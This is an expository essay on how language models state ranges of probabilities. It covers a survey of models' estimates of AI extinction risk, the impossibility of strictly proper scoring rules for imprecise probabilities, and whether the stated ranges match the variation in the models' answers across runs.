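The largest collection of probability ranges from language models is in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, a question whose answer nobody can check. The prompt asked for a best estimate, then two bounds "such that you are 90% confident the probability lies between them".

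Asking for a range of probabilities with a confidence level treats the probability itself as an unknown quantity. This makes sense for a coin, because enough tosses would reveal how often it tends to land heads. *LLM-Prior* (2025) prompts a model to describe a belief about that tendency as a beta distribution, a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Given no information about the coin, the model returned a distribution whose middle 90% ran from 5% to 95%. For someone "quite confident" in a belief centered on 50%, the middle 90% ran from 25% to 75%, and for someone "very certain" that the coin usually lands heads, it ran from about 77% to 98%.

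Human extinction can't happen repeatedly, so it's much less clear what a 90% range for its probability should contain. A model might give a range for the estimate that a better-informed forecaster would make, or it might describe the spread of published opinions. The second interpretation seems quite possible, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

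The models' best estimates had a median of 10%, and a typical range ran from roughly 2% to a little under 30%. This range is inferred from the effects of reasoning, which Kauk reports both as odds ratios and in percentage points. With maximum reasoning, the odds of the upper bound were 1.14 times as high as with medium reasoning, and the bound was 2.7 points higher. An upper bound of 28% with medium reasoning would fit, since its odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39, and multiplying them by 1.14 gives 0.44, or a probability of 30.7%. The same calculation puts the lower bound near 2%.

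That range extends well beyond the middle 90% of different models' best estimates, which ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. But it is much narrower than the middle 90% of answers from 1,321 AI researchers who had been asked the same question, which ran from 0% to 70%.

More reasoning widened the ranges without detectably moving the best estimates. The upper bound was about 4 points higher at maximum reasoning than with no reasoning. More expensive models also gave wider ranges, along with higher best estimates. A tenfold increase in price was associated with 49% higher odds for the upper bound and 13% higher odds for the lower bound. Newer models had higher upper bounds than older ones, even though their best estimates were no higher and agreed more closely with each other.

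A model that reasons for longer may give a wider range for extinction risk because it thinks of more ways for things to go wrong. We might expect more capable models to give narrower ranges if width measured only a lack of knowledge, but there is little evidence about extinction risk for them to know. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, the extra width that came with more reasoning didn't significantly improve coverage. For extinction risk, there is no way to tell whether the wider ranges are better.

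### Forecasting, risk assessment and medicine

Few other studies ask models for probability ranges. Forecasting research usually takes one number from the model's reply, as *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out. That paper's system represents the probability of an event as a distribution but reports only the mean as its forecast. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) calculates a range from the token probabilities of the different numbers the model could have written. Neither system asks the model to state the bounds in its reply.

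*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates from nine cybersecurity experts with estimates from language models playing the part of experts. Both groups estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. The models' probability estimates were close to the experts' but expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI systems. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes instructions that have the model consider the lowest and highest plausible success rates before it gives an estimate.

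Murray and colleagues combine the distributions of all the experts, so the total uncertainty depends on how much the experts disagree as well as how wide each expert's range is. Nine people with different careers have more to disagree about than one model given several personas, so the lower uncertainty doesn't necessarily mean that each simulated expert gave a narrow range.

Medical researchers seem to have asked mostly for single scores. On American medical licensing questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that older models almost always gave scores above 80 out of 100, in multiples of 5, whether or not the answer was right. The median was 90 for Llama 3.1 70B and 100 for GPT-3.5. A range might help doctors if it was wide when the model was guessing, but the studies of exam questions and trivia can't establish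 that it would help them.

### The effects of asking and rounding

A more elaborate request can make the probabilities worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave a model a sketch of a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked directly, the model estimated 2%. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Their weighted average was 1.9%, so the longer request barely changed the answer in this example.

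Jhang compared requests for several estimates with and without weights, on many problems whose correct probability follows from Bayes' rule. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using or ignoring the weights in the same reply changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the increase came from the request rather than the averaging. Asking for lower and upper bounds could similarly raise or lower the error, so comparisons between a range prompt and a single-score prompt mix the value of the range with the effect of asking for it.

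Rounding also makes widths harder to interpret. In *Rescaling confidence*, two open models put more than 90% of the probability on multiples of 5 when they were about to write a confidence score. If models round the bounds of a range in the same way, small differences in width mean little. A range of 82% to 88% would become 80% to 90%, while a range of 83% to 87% would become a single number, 85%, so a 2-point difference in width would grow to 10 points. Rounding may affect ranges near zero less, since the birdwatcher estimates included 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 3%, and Kauk's prompt allowed as many decimal places as the model needed.

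## How could a range of probabilities be shown to be wrong?

A claim is either true or false, so one outcome can't contradict a probability of 0.7 or a range of 0.6 to 0.8, and nothing can contradict a range of 0 to 1. Over many claims, a scoring rule can reward forecasters for reporting the single probability they believe. Under fairly mild conditions, no scoring rule can do the same for ranges, so anyone checking a range has to use weaker tests.

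### Counting how many claims come true

The obvious test is to collect claims that received the same range and count how many are true. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to 0.8 to each of 100 unrelated claims. If only 55 are true, the frequency lies outside the range, but this is weak evidence against it. If each claim had a 60% chance of being true, the number of true claims would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9, so 55 is only about one standard deviation below the expected 60. If we allow two standard deviations at each end, the range fails only when fewer than about 50 or more than 88 claims are true.

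Wide ranges pass this test easily. By the same calculation, "0.1 to 0.9" passes with any count from 4 to 96, so a forecaster who knows nothing can give it every time. A penalty for width would discourage this, but nobody knows how large it should be. The Winkler score uses the stated confidence level to balance width against misses, but a range of probabilities usually has no stated level.

As with coverage, the overall figure can hide opposite errors in different subjects, so it helps to check groups chosen in advance.

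A range such as "between 20% and 30%" can be read in two ways, and the frequencies to expect in different groups of cases depend on which is meant. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, ask what such a range means when it is given for the chance of rain. They concentrate on a model in which the chance itself changes from case to case, as in a series of coins with different biases, and the range covers the biases that occur. Different groups of cases can then have different frequencies, as long as they all lie in the range. If the range instead expresses ignorance about one coin with a fixed bias, every large group of tosses should have nearly the same frequency.

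### Comparing ranges with one another

Ranges can also be tested without outcomes, by checking whether they are coherent, meaning consistent with one another. The lower probabilities of rival answers must sum to at most 1, a rule that Yang and colleagues' software enforces. If at least one of the answers must be true, their upper probabilities must sum to at least 1. The upper probability of a claim must also equal 1 minus the lower probability of its denial, so a forecaster who gives "rain" a range of 0.6 to 0.8 must give "no rain" a range of 0.2 to 0.4.

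A forecaster who breaks these rules can lose money. Suppose the forecaster gives two rival candidates lower probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and treats each number as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if that candidate wins. Buying both bets costs $1.10, and at most one can pay, so the forecaster loses at least $0.10.

The rule about denials can reveal some faults that the sums do not. Suppose England and Wales are the only possible answers, and each is given a range of 0.3 to 0.5. These ranges pass both sum checks, but they break the rule because Wales's lower probability of 0.3 requires England's upper probability to be 0.7.

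Coherent ranges can still be badly wrong. A forecaster can give "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a range of 0.95 to 1 and its denial 0 to 0.05 without breaking any rule. Giving every claim a range of 0 to 1 is also coherent. The test is easy to pass when a claim and its denial appear in the same request, since the forecaster only has to subtract from 1. Asking about them separately makes the test harder.

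### Why scores work for single probabilities

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Any other report raises the expected penalty; reporting 0.6 or 0.8, for example, raises it to 0.22. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. A rule is still proper if other reports tie with the honest one, so a rule that gives every report the same penalty is proper but not strictly proper.

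One way to score a range is to turn it into a single number first. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) does this to apply the Brier score to experts' estimates for a medical expert system, a program that reasons from symptoms to diseases. But if the single number is the midpoint, "0.5" and "0 to 1" always get the same penalty, 0.25, because the width of the range doesn't affect the score.

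Adjusting for width doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a rule takes the Brier score of the midpoint and either adds or subtracts a tenth of the width. For each version, the table compares the range 0.6 to 0.8 with a single probability that has the same penalty when the claim is true.

| Report | Penalty if true | Penalty if false |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 to 0.8, with a charge for width | 0.11 | 0.51 |
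| 0.668 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 to 0.8, with a discount for width | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.735 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

With the charge, reporting 0.668 scores as well as reporting the range if the claim is true and better if it is false, so nobody has a reason to report the range. With the discount, the range beats 0.735 in the same way, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.735 should report the range instead.

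### The impossibility results

Changing the formula doesn't help either. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous, real-valued scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a slightly more general version in *Scoring imprecise credences*. They assume that the penalty is a number that depends only on the report and on whether the claim is true, and that similar ranges get similar penalties. They also assume that a rational forecaster regards only the honest report as acceptable, and that if one report is acceptable, so is any other that does at least as well whether the claim is true or false.

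Suppose two different ranges get the same penalty when the claim is true. Whichever has the lower penalty when the claim is false then does at least as well in both cases, so a forecaster whose honest range is the other one must also find it acceptable. A strictly proper rule makes the honest range the only acceptable choice, so it must give every range a different penalty when the claim is true.

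The second step shows that no continuous rule can do this. A range has two bounds, so the possible ranges form a two-dimensional area. If two ranges have penalties of 0.1 and 0.3, for example, we can draw two routes between them that meet only at their ends. The penalty changes gradually along each route, so it must equal 0.2 somewhere on both, which means two different ranges have the same penalty. The argument doesn't apply to single probabilities because they lie on a line, where only one route joins any two points.

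The rule still fails if the penalty has a few sudden jumps, because the same argument works inside any small patch of the map. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that infinite penalties don't help either.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, reaches a related result without assuming that similar ranges get similar scores. Accuracy scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, and only the scores for single probabilities have to change gradually. The other main assumption is that no coherent belief is dominated, meaning that no alternative is better in one outcome and at least as good in the other. Suppose a range for a coin landing heads has an accuracy of 0.8 if the coin does land heads. Single probabilities' scores change gradually, so one of them also has an accuracy of 0.8 in that case. If the two differed in accuracy when the coin landed tails,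 one would dominate the other, so they must be equally accurate there too. For every range, therefore, some single probability is exactly as accurate however the coin lands.

The assumption about dominance is the most open to dispute. Schoenfield defends it by pointing out that people who think evidence can require a range shouldn't want that range to be dominated. Someone who thinks ranges are always irrational would be happy for them to be dominated, but doesn't need the theorem.

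*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) starts with a stricter definition of a rule that makes honesty best: for every probability in the forecaster's range, the honest report must have an expected score at least as high as any other report's. A forecaster with no information would honestly report "0 to 1", so at a probability of 0.7, that report must do at least as well as "0.7". But a forecaster who believes the probability is exactly 0.7 must expect to do at least as well with "0.7" as with "0 to 1". The two reports must therefore have equal expected scores at 0.7, and the same argument applies to every other probability. A forecaster who knows the probability then expects no higher score for reporting it than for reporting "0 to 1". The paper proves that a rule meeting this definition must give every forecast the same score.

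### Changing what the score is for

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler themselves give up the requirement that the honest report be the only acceptable one. Under some further conditions, such as that a belief closer to the truth must score better, every range then scores the same as some single probability inside it. They accept this because they think a range's width reflects the quality of the evidence, which is different from accuracy. In their example, a historian knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence. This seems right, but it also means that we can't use a score based on accuracy to check whether a range has the right width.

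The philosopher James Joyce rejects the assumption that a range's accuracy is a single number. On one version of this view, if the claim is true, the range 0.6 to 0.8 has a set of Brier penalties from 0.04 to 0.16, so it is unclear whether the range did better or worse than 0.7, whose penalty is 0.09. Schoenfield has a second theorem that addresses this response. Suppose the only evidence about a coin is that its chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The range 0.05 to 0.95 and the single probability 0.5 are both symmetric between heads and tails, so the accuracy of each is the same whichever way the coin lands. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 for heads, it would also be more accurate for tails, and would dominate 0.5. So 0.5 is never less accurate than the range, even if accuracy is not a single number.

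Another philosopher, Jason Konek, has developed scores that balance avoiding error against being informative. Singh and colleagues explain that these scores depend on the Hurwicz criterion, which rates an option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected results. With suitable weights, a range can be the best report. The drawback is that the best report then depends on the forecaster's caution as well as the evidence, so two people with the same information could give ranges of different widths.

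Fröhlich and Williamson argue that a range can be evaluated only in relation to a source of data and a decision. In their approach, the user of a forecast picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and the forecast's score is the loss that results. Suppose the loss is 1 for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet. If the chance of rain is between 20% and 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has a worst-case expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the user carries it. A forecast of "0% to 30%" leads to the same action and gets the same score, so the lower bound could be badly wrong without affecting the score for this decision.

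They also find that the range with the best score need not be calibrated, whereas the single probability with the best score is. In their framework, a range can still be useful when the forecaster doesn't know what losses the user faces, because one number may not serve every user well.

Singh and colleagues also involve the user, who tells the forecaster how a range will turn into a decision and then pays the forecaster a share of the results. If the user announced a fixed rule, such as always acting on the midpoint, 0.7 would lead to the same action and payment as 0.6 to 0.8. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user choose the rule at random after the forecaster has reported. The user might draw a fraction of one quarter and act on the probability a quarter of the way up the range, which is 0.65 for a range of 0.6 to 0.8. Since the fraction could be anything from 0 to 1, both bounds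 affect the payment, and only the honest range gives the right probability for every fraction.

This rule is strictly proper, but only if the forecaster resolves uncertainty in the same way as the user. When the fraction is one quarter, the forecaster, like the user, must judge the payment as though the probability were 0.65. A forecaster who always settles on 0.7 would expect to earn more by reporting 0.7 alone. The proof also requires the user to have a single best action for every probability. This condition suits decisions about how much to invest better than decisions about whether to carry an umbrella.

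### Learning a person's range from bets

Economists often measure a single probability by finding a bet that a person considers equally good. If someone is indifferent between winning $20 if it rains and winning $20 for drawing a red ball from an urn with 66 red balls in 100, economists take the person's probability of rain to be 0.66. This method can't identify a range because people differ in how much they dislike bets with unknown probabilities. *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill) assumes that a person values a bet at α times its lower probability plus 1 − α times its upper probability, where a higher α means more caution. Suppose a person values a bet on an event at 0.66 and a bet against it at 0.26. A range of 0.5 to 0.9 fits both values if α is 0.6, but so does a range of 0.65 to 0.75 if α is 0.9.

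The researchers solve this with urns whose contents are only partly known. An urn of 100 balls might contain at least 50 red and at least 10 blue, while the other 40 could be either color, so the probability of drawing red is between 0.5 and 0.9. They look for an urn that makes the person indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. Caution affects both bets in each comparison equally, so it cancels out and the urn's range is the person's range for the event.

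The method works only if the person wants to win the money, prefers urns with more guaranteed winning balls, and is equally cautious about urns and events. The range is unique only if α is not exactly 0.5, and the procedure for finding the urn assumes that α is above 0.5. People must also treat each choice separately, because someone who worked out how their answers determine which bets are available could do better by reporting 0 to 0, 0 to 1 or 1 to 1. This seems to have been rare, since only one participant gave such ranges for more than half of the events.

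Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the method on 233 students in three experiments. In one, 101 students learned the results of 4, 20 or 100 draws from a bag of 100 green and yellow chips, with each chip put back before the next draw, and then bet on the color of the next chip. The students also stated ranges directly for other bags, so the researchers could compare the two methods between groups.

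| Share of green in earlier draws | Number of draws | Median width from bets | Median width when stated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 4 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The ranges from bets narrowed sharply as the evidence grew, but the stated ranges hardly narrowed when half the draws were green. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that the two methods give similar results overall but that stated ranges may exaggerate imprecision when people have plenty of information. The table supports a stronger warning, because after 100 draws with half green, the typical stated range was five times as wide as the typical range from bets. Students who gave wider ranges with one method tended to give wider ones with the other, but the correlation was only 0.23.

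The median width was exactly 0.50 in five of the six cases, which suggests that many students chose a conventional width or barely moved the answer slider. Some of these ranges are clearly too wide. After 50 green chips in 100 draws, a range of 0.25 to 0.75 implies that the bag could plausibly contain only 25 green chips, but such a bag would almost never produce 50.

### Ranges with nothing at stake

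The chip experiment shows that the width of a stated range can be criticized without a scoring rule, by controlling the evidence and checking whether the range fits it. Yang and colleagues' letter puzzle works in a similar way, by varying the number of examples given to a model. But the check only works if someone can determine what range the evidence supports, which is rarely possible for the questions people most want ranges for.

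Without such control, a person can widen a range to avoid blame, or narrow it to look well informed, without penalty. Paying for accuracy wouldn't fix this by itself, because the impossibility results apply to payments as well as other numerical scores. The betting method avoids those results by using choices instead of a score, but it depends on a respondent who wants to win. A language model that writes "0.6 to 0.8" has nothing to win, so we would need an independent reason to treat its choices between hypothetical urns as evidence of what it believes.

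For a question like Kauk's about human extinction, there is no group of similar cases to count and no known body of evidence to compare with the width of the range, so coherence is the only one of these tests that still applies. A model that gives a range of 2% to 28% for extinction should, when asked separately, give a range of 72% to 98% for humans not going extinct. A different answer would show that at least one of the two ranges was wrong, but not which one.

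## Do reported ranges match how much a model's answers vary?

A researcher can compare a model's range with the model's other answers even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model reports a range of 0.65 to 0.75 for a claim but gives 0.85 when a user words the question slightly differently, the range leaves out an answer the model gave.

The comparison involves three measurements. Reported width is the distance between the two bounds in a single reply. Sampling spread is how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt many times. Prompt spread is how much they differ when the same question is reworded or reframed.

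Near a temperature of zero, a model gives almost the same answer each time it is sampled on the same prompt, even though it has no more information than at higher temperatures. The range it writes can't reflect this change, because the prompt doesn't normally state the temperature. Answers can still vary between different prompts at any temperature.

### A direct test

Suppose a researcher wants to test the range a model gives for the probability that a certain bill will become law by June. The researcher writes ten wordings of the question that should all get the same probability, asks the model for a single probability with each, and then uses one of the wordings to ask for a range. The first check is whether the range contains the single probabilities. Repeating the test with other claims shows whether those with wider ranges also have more scattered single probabilities, and asking for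 a range with the other wordings shows whether the range changes too.

In an invented example, the ten wordings produce 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.68, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.85, and the model reports a range of 0.65 to 0.75. The range is centered close to the answers' average of 0.71, but it contains only five of them, and they span 0.30, three times its width. If another wording produced a range of 0.76 to 0.86, the two ranges wouldn't overlap, and the reported range would be no steadier than the single number it was supposed to improve on.

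A range of 0 to 1 contains every possible answer, so containment means little without also checking whether ranges are wider for claims on which the model's answers vary more. However, probabilities near 0 or 1 can't vary much, and ranges there have to be narrow, so width and spread would rise and fall together even if the model didn't account for its own instability. Comparing claims with similar average probabilities avoids this problem. The standard deviation is a better measure of spread than the distance from the lowest answer to the highest, which grows with the number of wordings. For normally distributed answers, that distance averages 2.3 standard deviations with five wordings and 4.5 with fifty. Each wording also needs several runs, or the measured prompt spread will include sampling spread.

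The result would help to show what a reported range represents. If the model has an imprecise belief with no exact value behind it, its single probabilities may vary across wordings but should mostly stay inside the range. If it instead picks a number and adds a conventional margin, the range for each wording will surround the number given for that wording and miss many of the numbers given for other wordings.

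When a model gives a range for a quantity, the spread of its own estimates across runs sets only a minimum width. A 90% range should normally be wider than that, because the model might estimate Montreal's population at 1.85 million in every run and still have good reason to be unsure.

No published study seems to have run this test for either kind of range. One reason may be that, as *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, researchers have no widely accepted way to evaluate uncertainty about probabilities.

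Yang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. For the same questions, they asked for probability ranges and also took the lowest and highest single probabilities from five runs. They report how well the width of each range predicts mistakes, but they don't compare the widths question by question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on AmbigQA, the AUROC was 0.713 for the reported ranges and 0.598 for the ranges built from repeated runs. Widths that ranked the questions identically would have the same AUROC, so these almost certainly ranked them differently. However, the prompts also differed. One prompt asked how likely an answer was to be correct, and the other asked how likely it was that someone would give that answer.

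### Joining ranges from several runs

Most of the other evidence is indirect. Bahaj and colleagues joined several of GPT-4o-mini's ranges for the same question by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. If the model gave the same range in every run, joining would change nothing. The table shows the percentage of ranges that contained the right answer, averaged over the five confidence levels. The fourth column shows the percentage calculated for three joined ranges if misses in different runs were independent.

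| Subject | One range | Three joined | Three joined, if misses were unrelated | Nine joined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medicine | 60.3% | 70.6% | 93.7% | 81.8% |
| Company finance | 18.3% | 33.9% | 45.4% | 55.0% |
| General knowledge | 68.0% | 76.1% | 96.7% | 84.6% |

The nine ranges came from prompts with different confidence levels, but the level hardly affected this model's ranges, so they are much like nine answers to the same prompt.

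On the medical questions, joining the ranges from three runs raised coverage by about 10 points from 60.3%, so a single range leaves out some of the variation between runs. Coverage would have reached 93.7% if the runs had missed independently, so a range that misses the answer in one run usually misses it in the next. The finance ranges varied more, perhaps because the model had so little information that it made a new guess each time.

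Joined ranges can also contain the correct answer by luck. If one run gives "2 to 4" and another gives "20 to 40", the joined range includes 10, which is outside both original ranges. Widening a range tends to raise coverage, so a fairer test would compare joined ranges with single ranges widened by the same factor.

Averaging the bounds didn't help. On the medical questions, the average of three ranges contained the answer 56.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single range. This could happen if the model occasionally gives a range far from the answer. Suppose the answer is 3 and the runs give "2 to 4", "2 to 4" and "20 to 40". Two of the three ranges contain the answer, but the average of all three, "8 to 16", does not.

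### Does each run see only part of the distribution?

Epstein and colleagues propose one explanation for both the movement between runs and the flat coverage they found at different confidence levels. They suppose that a model has a full distribution for the answer but in each run uses only a slice of it, which starts at a random place and holds a share β of the probability. If β is 0.65, one run might use the part between the 10th and 75th percentiles and another the part between the 30th and 95th. In each run, the model treats that slice as the whole distribution.

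At a stated level of 1 − α, the model's lower bound cuts off a share α/2 of the slice, which is αβ/2 of the full distribution. The upper bound cuts off the same amount at the other end. The range therefore holds

β − αβ = (1 − α) × β

of the full distribution. If that distribution is well calibrated, this is also the coverage of a range from a single run. (One line of the published proof has (1 − α)/β instead, but this must be a misprint, because at the 90% level it would give a share of 1.38.)

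With β = 0.65, the predictions can be set beside GPT-4o-mini's results on the Fermi questions.

| Stated level | Predicted coverage | Observed coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

The hypothesis explains why coverage stalls far below the stated level, because no range can hold more than the slice does. But the table supports it only weakly, because the value 0.65 comes from the same results it is meant to explain, and a constant coverage of 62% would fit the three figures slightly better.

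A more distinctive prediction is that both bounds should move a lot between runs, and in the same direction. Suppose a model's full distribution for Montreal's population is normal, with the middle 90% between 1.75 and 1.95 million. If β is 0.65, the lower bound should fall anywhere from 1.74 to 1.83 million, and the upper bound from 1.87 to 1.96 million. Runs with a high lower bound should also have a high upper bound, because the whole slice shifts.

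If this is right, the correct 90% range can be recovered from repeated runs. Epstein and colleagues prove that the 5th percentile of many lower bounds and the 95th percentile of many upper bounds approach the ends of that range, whatever β is. In the example, the lower bounds are spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution, so the 5th percentile of the lower bounds is exactly the 5th percentile of the full distribution. But they didn't test whether the bounds move as predicted. They describe a related method that samples many answers to each question, but decided not to run it because of the cost.

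The joined ranges from Bahaj and colleagues allow a rough check, because they come from the same model. Three random starting points in an interval of length 1 − β are, on average, half that length apart from the lowest to the highest. Three joined ranges should therefore have a coverage of

(1 − α) × β + (1 − β)/2.

On the medical questions, single ranges at the 90% level had 60.4% coverage, which implies a β of 0.67 and a joined coverage of 77%. The actual joined coverage was 71%. It was 76% on general knowledge, compared with a predicted 80%, and 35% on company finance, compared with a predicted 58%. The ranges moved, but by less than the hypothesis requires. The finance result is the least informative because the calculation assumes a calibrated full distribution, which a model is unlikely to have when answering questions about company reports it hasn't seen.

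A less exact version of the idea is still plausible. Epstein and colleagues note that a model's reasoning narrows its uncertainty about the answer it will give. If the model takes "Montreal" to mean the city in one run and the metropolitan area in another, it will write two narrow ranges more than 2 million apart, because each range reflects only the uncertainty that remains after the model has chosen a meaning.

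The center of a model's range would have to move a lot between runs, however, to account for the overprecision of recent models. If a range implies a standard deviation of σ and its center moves between runs with a standard deviation of τ, the combined standard deviation is √(σ² + τ²). When τ is half of σ, accounting for this movement widens the range by only 12%. GPT-5.4's 90% ranges on the news questions were about 70% as wide as they should have been, so τ would have to be about as large as σ to explain the shortfall.

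Numerical forecasts don't generally seem to vary much when a model is asked the same question again. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a model for a forecast three times for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than between repeats. The remaining 4% corresponds to a fifth of the overall standard deviation. If the overall standard deviation were 5 percentage points, repeats of the same forecast would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is small compared with most sensible ranges.

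### Can a model describe its own answers?

To give a range that matches the spread of its sampled answers, a model needs some information about how those answers would vary. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have this information by asking them to summarize, in text instead of numbers, all the answers they might give to a question. If a model names Paris as the main city of France in three runs out of four and Toulouse or Marseille in the rest, a good summary should mention all three cities and give Paris as the most likely.

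To score a summary, they took a new answer from the model, hid one word, and had a second model guess it twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading 50 sampled answers. If the summary carries the same information as the samples, the two guesses should agree. The score measures how far apart the guesses are, so lower is better. The table gives scores in thousandths for three of the 20 models.

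| Model | Plain answer | Summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 of its own answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

When these models were asked to describe the alternatives, their replies reflected the range of their own answers less well than a plain answer with no stated uncertainty. A few small models were exceptions and scored a point or two higher than with plain answers. The four models trained to reason at length also scored lower than with plain answers, by 1 to 12 points, when they summarized without seeing sample answers. But when Kirchhof and colleagues showed models 20 of their own answers and asked for a summary, the summaries scored higher than plain answers for every model except the smallest. On one set of questions, these summaries scored 88 for Qwen2.5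 72B, and human summaries of the model's answers scored 90. This suggests that models can summarize the range of their answers well, but that most need to see a sample of those answers first.

The plain answer is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it is a perfect summary whenever a model always gives the same answer to a question, as Qwen2.5 72B did about half the time. The model's typical mistake was to overstate its uncertainty. In 36% of cases, its reasoned summary listed several possible answers when its samples contained only one. Ranges for quantities usually have the opposite problem and are too narrow.

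Showing a model its own ranges has been less successful. Bahaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier ranges for each question and had it choose the most likely one and propose a better one. On the medical questions, the ranges it chose contained the answer 60.6% of the time, about as often as a range picked at random, and the ranges it proposed did so only 51.0% of the time. But the prompt presented the earlier ranges as other people's answers and asked for the most likely one, so the model had no reason to write a range that spanned them all.

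*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) considers two explanations for how a model arrives at the confidence it states. The model could read it from an internal state, or it could have no reliable state to read and need to explore its possible answers first. Kirchhof and colleagues' results favor the second explanation for the models they tested, though exploring answers in a single chain of reasoning wasn't enough. A model could still contain information about how much its answers vary that doesn't reach its reply. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* reports that a model's internal activations do predict how widely its sampled numbers will vary.

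Other comparisons between stated uncertainty and variation also show a weak link. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a measure of whether how firmly a model words its answers matches how rarely its repeated answers contradict one another. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Its stated confidence rose with the token probability of its chosen option in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. Stated confidence was generally less closely linked to how concentrated the probability was across all the options, and it often fell as the probability became more concentrated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the worst overconfidence on difficult exam questions occurred when a model's first-token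 probabilities were widely dispersed. Sampling from dispersed probabilities would produce different answers on different runs, yet the models' stated confidence was still high.

### Steady answers can hide uncertainty

These comparisons use variation between runs as the measure of the model's real uncertainty, so they treat a mismatch as a fault in what the model reports. The mismatch could instead occur because variation between runs is a poor measure of that uncertainty.

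To be right as often as possible, an agent should always give its most probable answer, even when it is uncertain. If A has a 70% chance of being correct and B has 30%, always answering A is right 70% of the time, while answering A in 70% of runs and B in the other 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But if someone asks the same agent for the probability of A, it should report 0.7. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues formally that an agent aiming at accuracy can report its probabilities faithfully even though the frequencies of its answers don't match them.

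Experiments by Jang and colleagues show how much a model's reported uncertainty can differ from the variation in its answers. GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 distribution but couldn't draw from it, and its answers barely varied even when the task called for variety. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. This repetition isn't evidence that the model was confident in its answers, since a request for a random number has no single correct answer.

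Training to follow instructions seems to cause much of this steadiness. Jang and colleagues measured how far models' answers were from a requested distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after such training. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. For OLMo 2, whose developers released the model from every training stage, it rose at each step, from 0.24 to 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code didn't have this effect. So a company could reduce a model's sampling spread without giving it new knowledge, and ranges that matched the spread would then narrow without justification.

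Models also differ greatly in how much their answers vary. *CogGym* (2026) asked several models questions from psychology experiments and compared the variation across repeated runs with the variation across human participants. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the human variation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38%, Gemma 4 14% and Claude Opus 10%. Some shortfall is reasonable, since one person answering ten times would also vary less than ten people. But it's hard to believe that GPT-5.2 was seven times as uncertain as Claude Opus about the same questions.

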